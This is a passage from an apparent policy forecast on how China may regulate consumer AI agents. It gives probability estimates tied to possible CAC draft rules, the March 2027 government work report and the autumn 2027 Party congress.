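These are also this report's own estimates, and the first three add up to 100 percent. They imply that promotion will probably continue to determine whether consumer agents spread, and that security concerns will mostly lead to conditions on phones, payments and particular uses. Qiheng Chen's position fits the forecast best for the next year. Trivium's may fit the following years better, because a government planning for a decade can wait until after the 2027 target date to tighten the rules.

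These estimates should change most if CAC publishes a draft rule on agents. CAC finalized its generative AI rules 90 days after publishing the draft and its human-like AI rules after 104 days, though the deep synthesis rules took ten months. A draft on agents would therefore have to appear by about the end of September 2027 to become a rule that year. If one appears by then, the chance of some filing duty rises to about 80 percent. If not, it falls to about 15 percent, mostly because the internet services regulation or a financial regulator could still impose one.

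The government work report in March 2027 is the next scheduled indication of the official line. If it again calls for a faster roll-out of agents, the estimates stay roughly the same. If it drops agents or mentions them only under security, the chance of a campaign rises to around 40 percent even without a scandal, because ministries would read either change as permission to act.

The Party congress due in autumn 2027 could favor either promotion or security. Officials might clean up agents beforehand to avoid embarrassment, or keep quiet about problems until it is over, as some seem to have done with failing lending platforms. A cluster of reports of harm in the months after the congress would suggest that officials had kept quiet.
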